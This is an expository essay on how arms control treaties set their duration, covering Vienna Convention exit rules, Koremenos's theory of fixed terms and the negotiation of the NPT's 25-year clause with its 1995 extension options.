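# Duration Clauses in Arms Control Treaties and the 1995 Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

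## How a treaty's life is fixed and how it can end

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states limit, reduce or give up particular weapons. Their last few articles usually include a duration clause, which sets how long the treaty stays in force and how the parties may extend it. Some treaties have a fixed term, which ends on a set date or a set number of years after the treaty takes effect. Others have unlimited (or "indefinite") duration, which means they have no end date. The lack of an end date does not prevent a state from leaving.

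The central case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 with its long-term future undecided. Its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used both fixed terms and unlimited duration in their treaties on missiles and warheads, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tied some of its end dates to conditions. Drafters of proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence have begun to draw on these precedents.

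### Starting, expiring and leaving

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is the general code on how states make, apply and end treaties. It defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Signing is often only the first step, and governments must then ratify the treaty. It enters into force on the date or event specified in its text.

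When a treaty's fixed term runs from entry into force, a long gap after signing delays the end of the term. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which combines the text with a short history, the first states signed in July 1968, but the treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970. Its 25-year term therefore ran to 1995 rather than 1993. START I, a 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a 15-year term that began about three years after signing. The Soviet Union had broken up in the meantime, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took its place as parties, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

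If a treaty's term ends on a calendar date, a delay in ratification shortens it. The Washington Naval Treaty, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922), had a first term ending on 31 December 1936. The five powers signed it in February 1922 but did not deposit their ratifications until August 1923, which shortened the term by a year and a half.

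A treaty expires for all parties when its term runs out, whereas withdrawal ends it only for the party that leaves. Suppose ten states agree to cap their submarine fleets for twenty years. If one withdraws in year eight, the other nine caps remain. If the parties have not agreed to an extension by the end of the twenty years, all ten caps lapse, including those of states that would have kept them.

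This difference between withdrawal and expiry nearly disappears when a treaty has only two parties. The international lawyer Laurence Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that withdrawal by either side of a bilateral treaty ends it for both. Withdrawal still differs from expiry in requiring a decision and a public announcement. Drafters can also let one party's withdrawal end a treaty that has more than two parties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice of termination from any one of the five powers ended the treaty for all five.

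States occasionally withdraw from treaties. Helfer counted 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004 and found that states had withdrawn at least once from 191 of them, or 3.5 per cent. A departing state's obligations continue in full during the notice period, which is the time between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect. The state remains answerable afterwards for any breach it committed before leaving.

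An extension keeps a treaty in force past its first term through a decision made under the treaty's own provisions. A rolling extension is a series of fixed periods, each following the last automatically or after a vote. Two treaties with the same ten-year term can still differ greatly in their default rule, which determines whether a treaty lapses or continues if the parties decide nothing.

In a treaty with many parties, amending the text is much harder than extending the treaty. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amending agreement does not bind a party that declines to join it, unless the treaty has its own rule. The NPT's rule requires approval by a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. Even then, the amendment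 binds only the states that ratify it. The decision on the NPT's length needed only a simple majority of the parties, and states that opposed the extension had to accept it or withdraw.

Suspension pauses obligations without ending the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed a power at war, after notifying the others, to suspend most of its obligations until hostilities ended. All five powers were then to meet and consider what changes the treaty needed.

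Many arms control treaties also provide for a review conference, a regular meeting at which the parties assess how the treaty is working but do not decide whether it continues. The NPT allows one every five years.

### The background rules of the Vienna Convention

States can agree on whatever terms they like for ending a treaty. The Vienna Convention matters when they have written no such terms, or when one of them claims a ground for leaving that the treaty does not mention. The Convention entered into force in January 1980 and applies only to treaties its parties concluded after that, which excludes the NPT and everything older. The United States has never ratified it, so it does not directly govern the later US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties either. Its rules bear on these cases as evidence of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. Helfer treats it as an open question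 whether the exit rules are customary law, though he cites one commentator, Mark Villiger, who thinks even the most contested of them has since become custom.

Under the basic rule in Article 54, a treaty may end, or a party may leave, in the way the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. The parties can therefore end any treaty, or waive its notice period, if they all agree. A state that tries to withdraw without meeting the treaty's conditions is still a party, and if it stops carrying out its obligations it may well be in breach.

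Article 56 covers treaties that have no clause on ending or leaving. The presumption is that a party may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that has this right must give at least twelve months' notice.

This wording was a compromise within the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the Convention. In 1957 Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice had proposed that such treaties should last until all the parties agreed to end them, with exceptions for classes such as alliances and commercial treaties. His successor, Sir Humphrey Waldock, preferred to sort treaties by type, and his 1963 draft listed disarmament treaties among those that "shall continue in force indefinitely". The drafters disagreed over the lists, so they referred instead to a treaty's "nature" and the parties' intention, without defining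 either. Under Waldock's draft, a party could have left a disarmament treaty with no exit clause only by general consent.

The rule has some practical effect. Helfer cites a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 randomly chosen agreements, which found that more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause. He also describes North Korea's 1997 attempt to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no such clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the covenant did not permit withdrawal, and the UN Secretary-General rejected the attempt on separate grounds. North Korea seems to have accepted the outcome, and in 2000 it sent the committee an overdue report.

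Article 60 concerns material breach, which means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the injured one may terminate or suspend it, in whole or in part. If it has more, termination requires the agreement of every party except the offender. A state acting alone can only suspend the treaty, either towards the offender if the breach specially affects that state, or more broadly if the treaty is one in which a breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". Arms limits fit that description rather well, since each state holds back on the understanding that its rivals are doing the same. A state that learns of a breach and carries on as before can lose the right to invoke it.

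Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, is narrower than its title suggests. The drafters framed it as a prohibition with an exception. To use it, a state must show that:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the obligations that remain.

A state also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. A new weapon or a hostile government in the other capital might not count as unforeseen, because arms negotiators routinely consider such possibilities. Arms control treaties usually make withdrawal easier through a supreme interests clause, which a state may use when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

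A state that invokes breach or changed circumstances must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. The notifying state may withdraw its notice before it takes effect.

### The clauses of seven treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of its five parties. Fifty years later, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on the same day. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty confined each side's defences against such missiles to two small areas. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each.

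The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of weapon, the two countries' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the number to be destroyed at 2,692. START I and its successor New START returned to long-range weapons and set central limits, the numerical ceilings on deployed warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers. New START, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic offensive arms, set these at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

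| Treaty | First term | Extension rule | Notice period | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To 31 December 1936 | Continues automatically, with no vote | Two years; one party's notice ends the treaty for all | Continues |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years from entry into force, then a conference on its future | A majority of the parties chooses indefinite duration or a further fixed period or periods | Three months, to all parties and the UN Security Council | None in the text |
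| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Five years, unless a fuller agreement replaces it | None in the text | Six months | Expires |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Not needed | Six months | Continues |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | Not needed | Six months | Continues |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, unless a later agreement replaces it | Successive five-year periods, if the parties so decide | Six months | Expires |
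| New START (2010) | Ten years, unless a later agreement replaces it | A period of no more than five years, if the parties so decide | Three months from receipt, or later if the notice so specifies | Expires |

Among the treaties with a fixed first term, only the Washington Naval Treaty stayed in force if the parties did nothing. The limits in the three US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties with fixed terms lapsed unless the parties acted. START I did require the parties to meet at least a year before the term ended to consider an extension, under Article XVII in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. New START required them to consider an extension only if one of them raised the matter.

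The NPT's entry in the last column is unusual because the treaty's drafters had the conference choose how to extend the treaty but wrote no rule for what would happen if it failed to choose.

Some provisions of a treaty can also expire before the treaty does. Article XV of the INF Treaty, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text*, gives the treaty unlimited duration, but Article XI allowed routine inspections of missile bases for only 13 years. The yearly quota fell over that time from 20 inspections to 15 and then to 10. The ban was to continue after the inspections ended.

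### The bargain inside the NPT

The NPT is the only one of the seven treaties that imposes different duties on different classes of party. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Article II bars the non-nuclear-weapon states from making or receiving them. Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that show whether nuclear material is going into weapons. Article IV affirms all parties' right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to share equipment and know-how. Article VI commits all parties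 to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

Article III provides for inspectors to check the promise in Article II, but Article VI has no deadline, figures or inspectors. According to the U.S. Department of State, most non-nuclear states argued throughout the negotiations that the nuclear powers should reduce their arsenals in exchange for other states giving up nuclear weapons, and some feared a permanent military disadvantage. On disarmament, they obtained an undertaking to negotiate. Each year the treaty continued, the non-nuclear-weapon states therefore made a definite sacrifice, while what the nuclear-weapon states had offered in exchange still lay mostly in the future. A government that doubted the nuclear-weapon states' good faith had a reason to want a date on which it could reconsider.

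## Why states choose a fixed term

A government that signs a treaty can estimate its gains in the first year far better than its gains in the twentieth. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos built a theory of duration clauses around this problem. In her account, a fixed term is insurance, because each state gives up the chance of a permanently good deal to avoid the risk of being locked into a bad one.

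In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) used a formal model to predict that states are more likely to choose a fixed term when the future is more uncertain and when they are more averse to risk. She also predicted that they are less likely to choose one when it is more burdensome, the main burden being to negotiate again when the term ends.

Uncertainty here refers to events after signature that the parties cannot control and that change how much each gains, such as a price collapse or a new technology. It does not include doubt about whether a partner is cheating, which states usually handle with inspections.

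### The insurance argument in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how the three factors interact. Two states share gains of 10 a year from an agreement, at first 5 each. Each values its income at the square root of the amount, so losing a given amount hurts more than gaining the same amount helps, which economists call risk aversion. After the first term, outside events change the split to 9 for one state and 1 for the other, and each state is equally likely to get the larger share.

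If the agreement is permanent, each state must keep the new split, which is worth (√9 + √1)/2 = 2 to each on average. If the agreement has a fixed term, the states can renegotiate an even split, at a cost to each of k a year. That is worth √(5 − k), which is more than 2 if k is below 1. Each state would therefore give up to a fifth of its expected income to have the fixed term.

Suppose instead that events can shift the split only to 6/4 or 4/6. Living with the result is then worth about 2.22 on average, and the fixed term is better only if k is below about 0.05. Average income is 5 in both cases, but the highest acceptable cost is about one-twentieth of what it was with the larger shift. States that did not mind risk would compare 5 with 5 − k and would never choose a fixed term.

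The states have to agree on the end date before they know who will do well. Once they know, the state receiving 9 values its position at 3 and an even split at 2.24 at most, so it would refuse to reopen a permanent agreement. If the agreement has a fixed term, that state loses its 9 when the term ends unless the two states can agree on a new arrangement.

A withdrawal clause can provide some of the same leverage as a fixed term. In a two-party treaty, the state receiving 1 could threaten to leave and so end the treaty for both. The threat is much weaker in a treaty with a hundred parties, because the other ninety-nine can carry on without it.

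The example also assumes that the states return to an even split, but a state that has grown stronger may demand more. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to gain power loses out when it accepts terms that make leaving harder. Such a state might want a short first term because it expects to do better in the next negotiation, more than because it wants protection against an uncertain future.

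Both motives seem to have shaped the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, an example used in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019). The agreement set export quotas to raise and stabilize the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted flexibility. A limited term with renegotiation at the end settled the dispute. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent over that time.

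### Learning how a treaty works

The 2005 model concerns unpredictable events. An earlier article, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), models uncertainty about the effects of the agreement itself. In this model, states learn how an agreement divides the gains only by living under it.

A summary of the article on the blog Monotonous Menagerie (2011) describes the simplest version, with two states and two periods. Each state first says how it expects to divide the gains, and the talks fail if their demands do not match. The states then choose between one agreement covering both periods and two shorter agreements, renegotiating in between. After the first period, both see how they have done and revise their beliefs.

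Under the longer agreement, a dissatisfied state can comply with it or violate it. A violation carries a penalty and leads to new talks. Under the shorter agreements, the states adjust the division without a violation. In the full model, the states choose either a permanent agreement from the start or a single fixed term followed by a permanent agreement. They also choose the length of the fixed term.

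Koremenos uses "noise" to mean changes in states' fortunes that the agreement did not cause. The more noise there is, the less the states learn from a trial period and the weaker the case for renegotiation. Suppose the unknown effect of an agreement has a variance (a measure of spread) of 4, the noise has a variance of 1, and both follow a bell curve. A state that does worse than expected should then attribute 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, of the shortfall to the agreement. If the noise has a variance of 16, the figure is only 20 per cent.

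Koremenos concluded that the NPT's parties faced this kind of uncertainty and adopted the solution her model predicts. During the negotiations, governments did not know who would join, how the treaty would affect their security or whether it would hold back their civil nuclear industries. The review conferences let them assess the treaty's effects together. Some early fears, such as that the treaty would prevent European integration, proved groundless. The political scientist Michal Onderco applies similar reasoning in *Networked Nonproliferation*, which traces the 25-year term to the concerns of American allies in Europe and quotes Italian and Swiss objections that nobody could foresee how nuclear technology and politics would develop.

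The NPT fits the model well in that it began with a fixed term and left the decision on permanence for later. It fits less well at the end of the term, when states in the model renegotiate the division of gains. The NPT's conference could decide only how long the treaty would continue, and changing the treaty's obligations required the much harder amendment procedure.

By the model's logic, noise also made a trial period less valuable. A non-nuclear-weapon state that had stayed safe for 25 years could hardly tell how much of its safety came from the treaty and how much from alliances or luck. A long trial partly makes up for this, since chance influences tend to average out over time.

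Learning can also end cooperation. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model an agreement that favours one party, although neither initially knows which. Disputes gradually reveal the answer, and either party can leave at any time. A party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. Such agreements can end earlier or later than would be best for the parties jointly, and vaguer terms prolong them by slowing learning. These parties can only stay or leave, whereas the states in Koremenos's model can respond to bad news by dividing the gains differently.

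Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that states reopen bilateral investment treaties when they discover new legal and political consequences of their commitments. This supports the learning mechanism, but it does not show that states need an end date to trigger it.

### Testing the theory on a random sample

Before Koremenos's project, most research on international cooperation relied on case studies that scholars had chosen to illustrate their theories. She instead drew a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, the register in which states publish their agreements. Her working paper *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) explains the method. She listed the agreements filed under selected headings in economics, the environment, human rights and security, put them in random order and checked each against a set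 of rules that excluded, for example, agreements too vague to judge whether a state had complied. She counted an extended treaty once, but a renegotiated treaty as a new one.

The sample had 145 agreements at that stage. Trained coders answered more than 500 questions about each text, including questions on duration, renegotiation and withdrawal. At least two coders worked independently on each agreement, and they disagreed on average on about 4 per cent of the quantitative questions.

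A separate team judged which problems the states had been trying to solve. To record high uncertainty, its members had to argue that shocks could substantially shift the gains from the agreement over time, or that it was very unclear how the agreement would work in practice. Separating the teams reduced the risk that a coder would infer uncertainty from an end date.

The data strongly supported the 2005 model's predictions. Fixed terms were more common when uncertainty and risk aversion were high, and less common when the cost was high. In her 2019 essay, Koremenos reports strong support for the link with uncertainty and describes a sample that had grown to 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004.

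Most of the agreements have a fixed term. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) reports that over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones do. Onderco, citing the 2005 article, reports that about half of security treaties have a fixed term, which averages five years. The NPT's first term was five times as long. Human rights treaties, by contrast, often have no end date.

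These shares only partly follow the level of uncertainty. In the 2009 sample, the coders found high uncertainty in 80 per cent of economic agreements, 68 per cent of security agreements, 48 per cent of environmental agreements and 43 per cent of human rights agreements. Economic agreements were the most likely both to involve high uncertainty and to have a fixed term. Security agreements, however, involved high uncertainty much more often than environmental ones but were no more likely to have a fixed term. The comparison is rough because each of these two groups had only 25 agreements and the figures come from different versions of the sample. Still, it suggests that uncertainty is not the only influence on how long security treaties last.

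The coding also requires much judgement. Negotiators do not always record the problems they were trying to solve, so the researchers often had to infer them from the agreement's goals and historical background. Koremenos acknowledges this and considers it unavoidable in a random sample.

A harder problem is that the sample contains only agreements that states concluded. Koremenos argues in the book that, when uncertainty is high, states cannot reach an agreement without a fixed term. A full test would need to include negotiations that failed because the parties could not agree on an end date.

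### Faster talks, shorter treaties

A fixed term may also help negotiators finish sooner. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) examined whether the duration clause affects negotiations, whereas Koremenos had treated it as a result of them. In a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed term or an otherwise short expected life.

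*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) provides the theory behind their study. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by breaking an agreement, so the agreement is easier to enforce. But they also have more to gain from good terms, so each side has more reason to hold out for them.

Suppose two states disagree over a share worth 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's. The share is worth about 4.5 over five years and 20 in a permanent agreement. With more than four times as much at stake in a permanent agreement, each state can justify waiting longer for the other to give way.

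Bearce and colleagues suggest that negotiators in a hurry can accept an end date, while those who want a more durable agreement can expect longer talks. The finding is a correlation, though. If the nature of a problem influences whether states choose a fixed term, as Koremenos's theory suggests, it may also influence how long they argue. The choice of term can also prolong the talks. Koremenos notes that states were still negotiating the NPT's duration clause six years after negotiations began, and that treaty ended up with a fixed term.

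### The case for permanence

Many international relations scholars hold that states make their promises credible by limiting their own freedom to back out. On this view, an end date seems to weaken a treaty from the start, because partners know when the obligation will lapse and can prepare for it. The threat of retaliation also weakens as the date approaches, because a state that expects no renewal has little future cooperation to lose by cheating in the final year.

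In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer identifies a similar danger in withdrawal clauses. He accepts that easy exit persuades more states to join and allows them to make deeper commitments, but it also encourages them to leave when compliance becomes inconvenient. Partners who fear this have less reason to invest in carrying out the treaty.

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko used the lifespan of agreements to measure commitment, and found that American treaties stayed on the US government's list of agreements in force longer than executive agreements, which do not go through the Senate's treaty procedure. In a 2019 essay replying to this work, Koremenos objects that Nyarko left out how long the parties had meant each agreement to last. An agreement written for three years has not failed if it disappears from the list after three years. She compares this to treatment for a broken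 limb, which has succeeded when hospital visits stop because the limb has healed.

She would measure how long the cooperation lasts instead of how long each agreement lasts. For instance, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967. The goods and their total value changed, but cotton remained important in all four, and the arrangement outlasted each agreement.

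Koremenos also points out that a state may readily accept a permanent treaty if its terms are so vague that they require little change. In her view, the coffee agreements arguably committed the United States more deeply than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did.

The value of a permanent agreement may depend on the investments its parties must make. In *Duration and Term Structure of Trade Agreements*, Guriev and Klimenko find that trade agreements are more likely to have fixed terms when the investments are specific to trade in one standard good. A fixed term rewards the initial investment and leaves the parties free to reconsider later ones. Agreements covering many sectors are more likely to be open-ended and require advance notice of termination.

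A non-nuclear-weapon state that never builds a weapons industry is also making something like an investment, because it relies on its neighbours' restraint for at least as long as it would need to catch up. It therefore has reason to want a long commitment from them, even if it would like a way out for itself.

### From treaties in general to arms control

States may simply copy some duration clauses. The political scientists Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam found in *Design in Context* (2014) that states tend to reuse clauses from their earlier agreements. Koremenos puts more weight on the problem the parties face. She argues that the agreements in her sample arose far more independently of one another than did the regional bodies studied in research on the influence of the European Union's institutions.

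That reply is less convincing for US-Russian arms control, where each treaty grew out of the last. START I allowed successive five-year extensions, New START allowed one extension of up to five years, and both would end early if a new agreement replaced them. Copying could explain the similarity, but so could the fact that the same two governments faced much the same problem each time.

Arms control agreements are a small part of the samples behind these findings. Of the 145 agreements in the 2009 sample, 71 were economic and 25 concerned security. The security group combines the register's headings for security and disarmament, and many of its agreements implement a 1951 American law on foreign aid. Koremenos notes that the larger sample includes almost all the major arms control agreements, but they are few, so the overall results depend mainly on agreements about other subjects.

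Disarmament agreements also differ from other security agreements, so an average across both can be misleading. In Koremenos's data, 63 per cent of disarmament agreements formally involve an intergovernmental organization in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

The gains from arms control are also harder to divide again. Coffee exporters could shift a few percentage points of quota from one country to another, but a government that decides after ten years that a missile treaty has favoured its rival has no such simple unit to bargain over. A series of short agreements produces durable cooperation only if each one takes effect before the last one expires. If the talks run late, both sides can lose their inspections, as happened for more than a year between the expiry of START I in 2009 and the start of New START.

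Uncertainty alone does not easily explain the two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on the same day in 1972. The parties and the international climate were the same, yet the freeze on missile launchers had a five-year term and the treaty on missile defences had no end date. The theory could account for this difference if the gains from the freeze were harder to predict, but missile defence technology was itself unsettled. A simpler explanation is that the freeze was a stopgap, with an end date because the negotiations were unfinished. Its text provided for a fuller agreement to replace it. The insurance model leaves out this motive.

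## What the NPT's 25-year clause meant

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT and wanted it to be permanent. Italy, West Germany and Switzerland objected, and the drafters could not easily ignore them because the treaty needed the signatures of the industrial countries most able to build nuclear weapons. The compromise was Article X.2, a two-sentence clause that lawyers were still interpreting in the months before the 1995 conference.

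### From unlimited duration to a conference

The negotiations took place in Geneva in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, with the American and Soviet delegates as co-chairmen. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker (1980) traced the clause through successive American and Soviet drafts. The American draft of 17 August 1965 provided that the treaty "shall remain in force indefinitely". The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 gave it "unlimited duration", the same words as in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The two governments kept the Soviet wording when they presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967. All these drafts let a state withdraw by invoking its supreme interests.

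Arms control treaties of the time were normally permanent. *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989), by the American government lawyer Thomas Graham, cites the test ban and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America, both permanent. In Geneva, Egypt argued that a treaty without an end date would be a lasting check on the spread of nuclear weapons. Canada warned that a fixed-term treaty might collapse when the term ended and would be less effective because of that risk.

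Italy's delegate argued against a permanent treaty on 24 October 1967. He said that future generations would live in a very different technological setting, and that an "iron corset" that could not adjust to history might burst. He added that some governments might face constitutional problems in signing a treaty with no time limit.

Switzerland raised the same objection in a memorandum to the committee the following month. It preferred a definite period followed by a conference to decide on renewal. It argued that the nuclear-weapon states could use the first period to limit their arsenals, and that if they failed, the other states could not be expected to have committed themselves indefinitely.

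Italy and West Germany had further reasons, tied to their place in NATO, to oppose an indefinite treaty. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) describes these reasons, drawing on a 1991 study by George Bunn, Charles Van Doren and David Fischer. Both governments worried that NATO might dissolve. They wanted to keep open the possibility that a European institution would one day have nuclear weapons, and they did not want to make an indefinite promise while the nuclear-weapon states made none to disarm. Bunn (1994), who had worked on the treaty as the first general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, adds that these countries relied on the American alliance as a substitute for their own nuclear weapons. The alliance was not of unlimited duration, so a permanent renunciation might have outlasted the protection that made it acceptable.

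Status mattered too. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) includes a declassified American intelligence report of strong Italian unhappiness with the "second-class status" of non-nuclear countries.

Italy proposed an alternative in October 1967 and redrafted it on 23 November. The treaty would last for "X years" and then renew automatically for terms of the same length, but only for governments that had not given six months' notice of leaving. Italy left the number blank so that other delegations could suggest one. If X had been ten, any party could have left at the end of any ten-year term without giving a reason, and the treaty would have stayed in force among the rest.

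The drafts already allowed a state to withdraw by invoking its supreme interests, but Italy thought this would be a dramatic move that others might follow, while leaving at the end of a fixed term would be routine. In Shaker's account, Italy considered the prospect of end-of-term departures the most effective way to induce the nuclear powers to disarm.

The co-chairmen responded on 18 January 1968 with new identical drafts, which provided for a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force. There, "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty" would decide whether it "shall continue in force indefinitely" or "be extended for an additional fixed period or periods". The drafters had accepted a limit on the first term but refused to let individual states leave easily.

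The American delegate explained that the treaty had to last long enough to serve as a stable foundation for nuclear disarmament measures. Shaker suggests that 25 years was also chosen because the nuclear age was barely that old, and the next 25 years seemed likely to bring at least as much change.

Several governments disliked the 25-year term. Spain asked for 20 years because it thought the gap between the first review conference, in year five, and the conference in year 25 was too long for a treaty that only the amendment procedure could change. West Germany reportedly preferred five or ten years. Brazil and India objected that a 25-year term would legitimize the growth of the existing arsenals. According to records in the National Security Archive, Australia's prime minister opposed giving up the nuclear option for 25 years when nobody could know how the region would develop.

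Italy resubmitted its proposal in February 1968, replacing the unspecified "X" years with 25. Canada replied that governments leaving at the end of a term would not take part in the renewal conference or have to explain their decision to the UN Security Council. The United States argued that the regular review conferences already gave the treaty the flexibility Italy wanted, and Article X.2 did not change.

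### Three ways to extend the treaty

The clause gave the conference three options. It could make the treaty permanent, extend it for one more period, or extend it for several.

Each option needed a majority of all the parties, including those that did not attend, so an absent state would in effect be voting against every option. A 1993 workshop report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *The NPT Extension Conference*, calculated that with 165 parties an option would need 83 votes. Bunn assumed 170 parties, which put the threshold at 86. If 80 per cent of them attended, 136 states would be present and an option would need the support of 63 per cent of those states.

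Permanent extension raised few legal questions, since the parties would keep their right to withdraw under Article X.1.

A single further period could be of any length, but the treaty would end for everyone when that period ran out. South Africa's Office of the Chief State Law Adviser stressed this in its *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994), completed less than four months before the conference opened.

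The plural "periods" was harder to explain. Bunn observed that two consecutive periods of 25 years are the same as a single period of 50. The South African lawyers made a similar point with four periods of five years and one of twenty, and added that an endless series of periods would have the same effect as permanence. If the plural meant only a sum of years, it added nothing to the clause. Because lawyers presume that drafters include every word for a purpose, Bunn and the South African lawyers both concluded that the option meant a rolling extension, in which the parties must have a chance to stop between one period and the next.

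A rolling extension can have either of two default rules, which the Office of the Chief State Law Adviser called "negative" and "positive" mechanisms. With a negative mechanism, a new period begins automatically unless the parties vote to stop. With a positive mechanism, the treaty expires when the current period ends unless the parties vote to continue.

The same votes can produce opposite results under the two rules. Suppose that 136 of 170 parties attend a meeting near the end of a period, that 76 want the treaty to continue and 60 want it to stop, and that either decision requires 86 votes, a majority of all parties. Neither side has enough votes, so the treaty survives if it continues by default and expires if it ends by default.

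Bunn favoured automatic continuation and found support for it in the drafting history. In his reading, the American and Soviet drafters took the idea of successive terms from Italy's proposal but removed each state's freedom to leave at the end of a term. This left a form of "group withdrawal", in which the parties could end the treaty together by declining to renew it. He offered this as a compromise in case too few states supported permanence. The treaty could last forever, and the non-nuclear-weapon states would keep a way to pressure the nuclear-weapon states. South Africa canvassed the idea before the conference, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

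The South African lawyers read the same history differently. They thought the drafters had replaced Italy's automatic extension with a conference. They still considered both mechanisms lawful, and they supported the positive one by citing the clause's wording that the parties "decide whether the Treaty shall continue in force". Graham's example of a rolling extension was also close to the positive mechanism. He imagined an unlimited series of 25-year periods, with the parties meeting at the end of each to certify that the treaty was working well and should continue.

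The argument from redundancy makes a rolling extension a sensible reading of "periods", but it doesn't establish which kind, and the clause contains no procedure for either. The drafters might also have used the plural out of habit, to cover both one period and several. Shaker cites another interpretation, by K. Narayana Rao, in which the conference could set periods of different lengths and make them depend on specified situations. The South African lawyers acknowledged that the choice between their two mechanisms would depend more on politics than on strict law.

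### The danger of a known end date

American officials disliked any fixed term partly because it might encourage countries to seek nuclear weapons when it ended. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the US Senate in 1968 that a deadline would give countries an incentive to consider going nuclear as soon as it passed. Two decades later, Graham made the point more strongly, arguing that if the parties knew the treaty might end on a set date, they would feel pressure to be ready to obtain weapons immediately afterwards.

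The fear rests on the time it takes to build a bomb. A state that needs five years of preparation and expects its rivals to be free of the treaty in 2020 has to start in 2015. Suspicion that a neighbour is preparing would be reason enough, even for a state that does not want nuclear weapons for their own sake, and the neighbour may be reasoning in the same way. Much of the work would be legal. A State Department analyst warned in 1968 that a country could put in place the means of making weapons material while still under the treaty, a condition he called "nuclear pregnancy", and then leave and build weapons quickly. He was writing about withdrawal, but the same preparations would serve a state waiting for the treaty to expire.

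A short extension would bring these calculations forward. Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, suggested extending the treaty for about two years to force the nuclear powers to conclude a ban on all nuclear tests. Bunn thought that some governments might use those two years to plan weapons programmes, and that keeping the option open could become a common strategy among states with the necessary expertise. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting (Closed)* (1995) shows that Ecuador's delegate raised the same objection to any single fixed period at a preparatory meeting in January 1995, arguing that it would encourage states to plan to produce or acquire weapons after the treaty expired.

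Italy and Switzerland had wanted a time limit so that the nuclear-weapon states would have to earn the treaty's renewal. Foster and Graham were thinking of its effect on all the other states. Both effects are plausible, and nothing in the negotiating record shows which would have been stronger. A permanent treaty does not entirely remove the danger Foster and Graham had in mind, since a state can prepare in secret and then withdraw at three months' notice. But a withdrawing state acts alone and has to give the Security Council its reasons, whereas expiry would free all the parties on the same day without requiring any of them to explain themselves.

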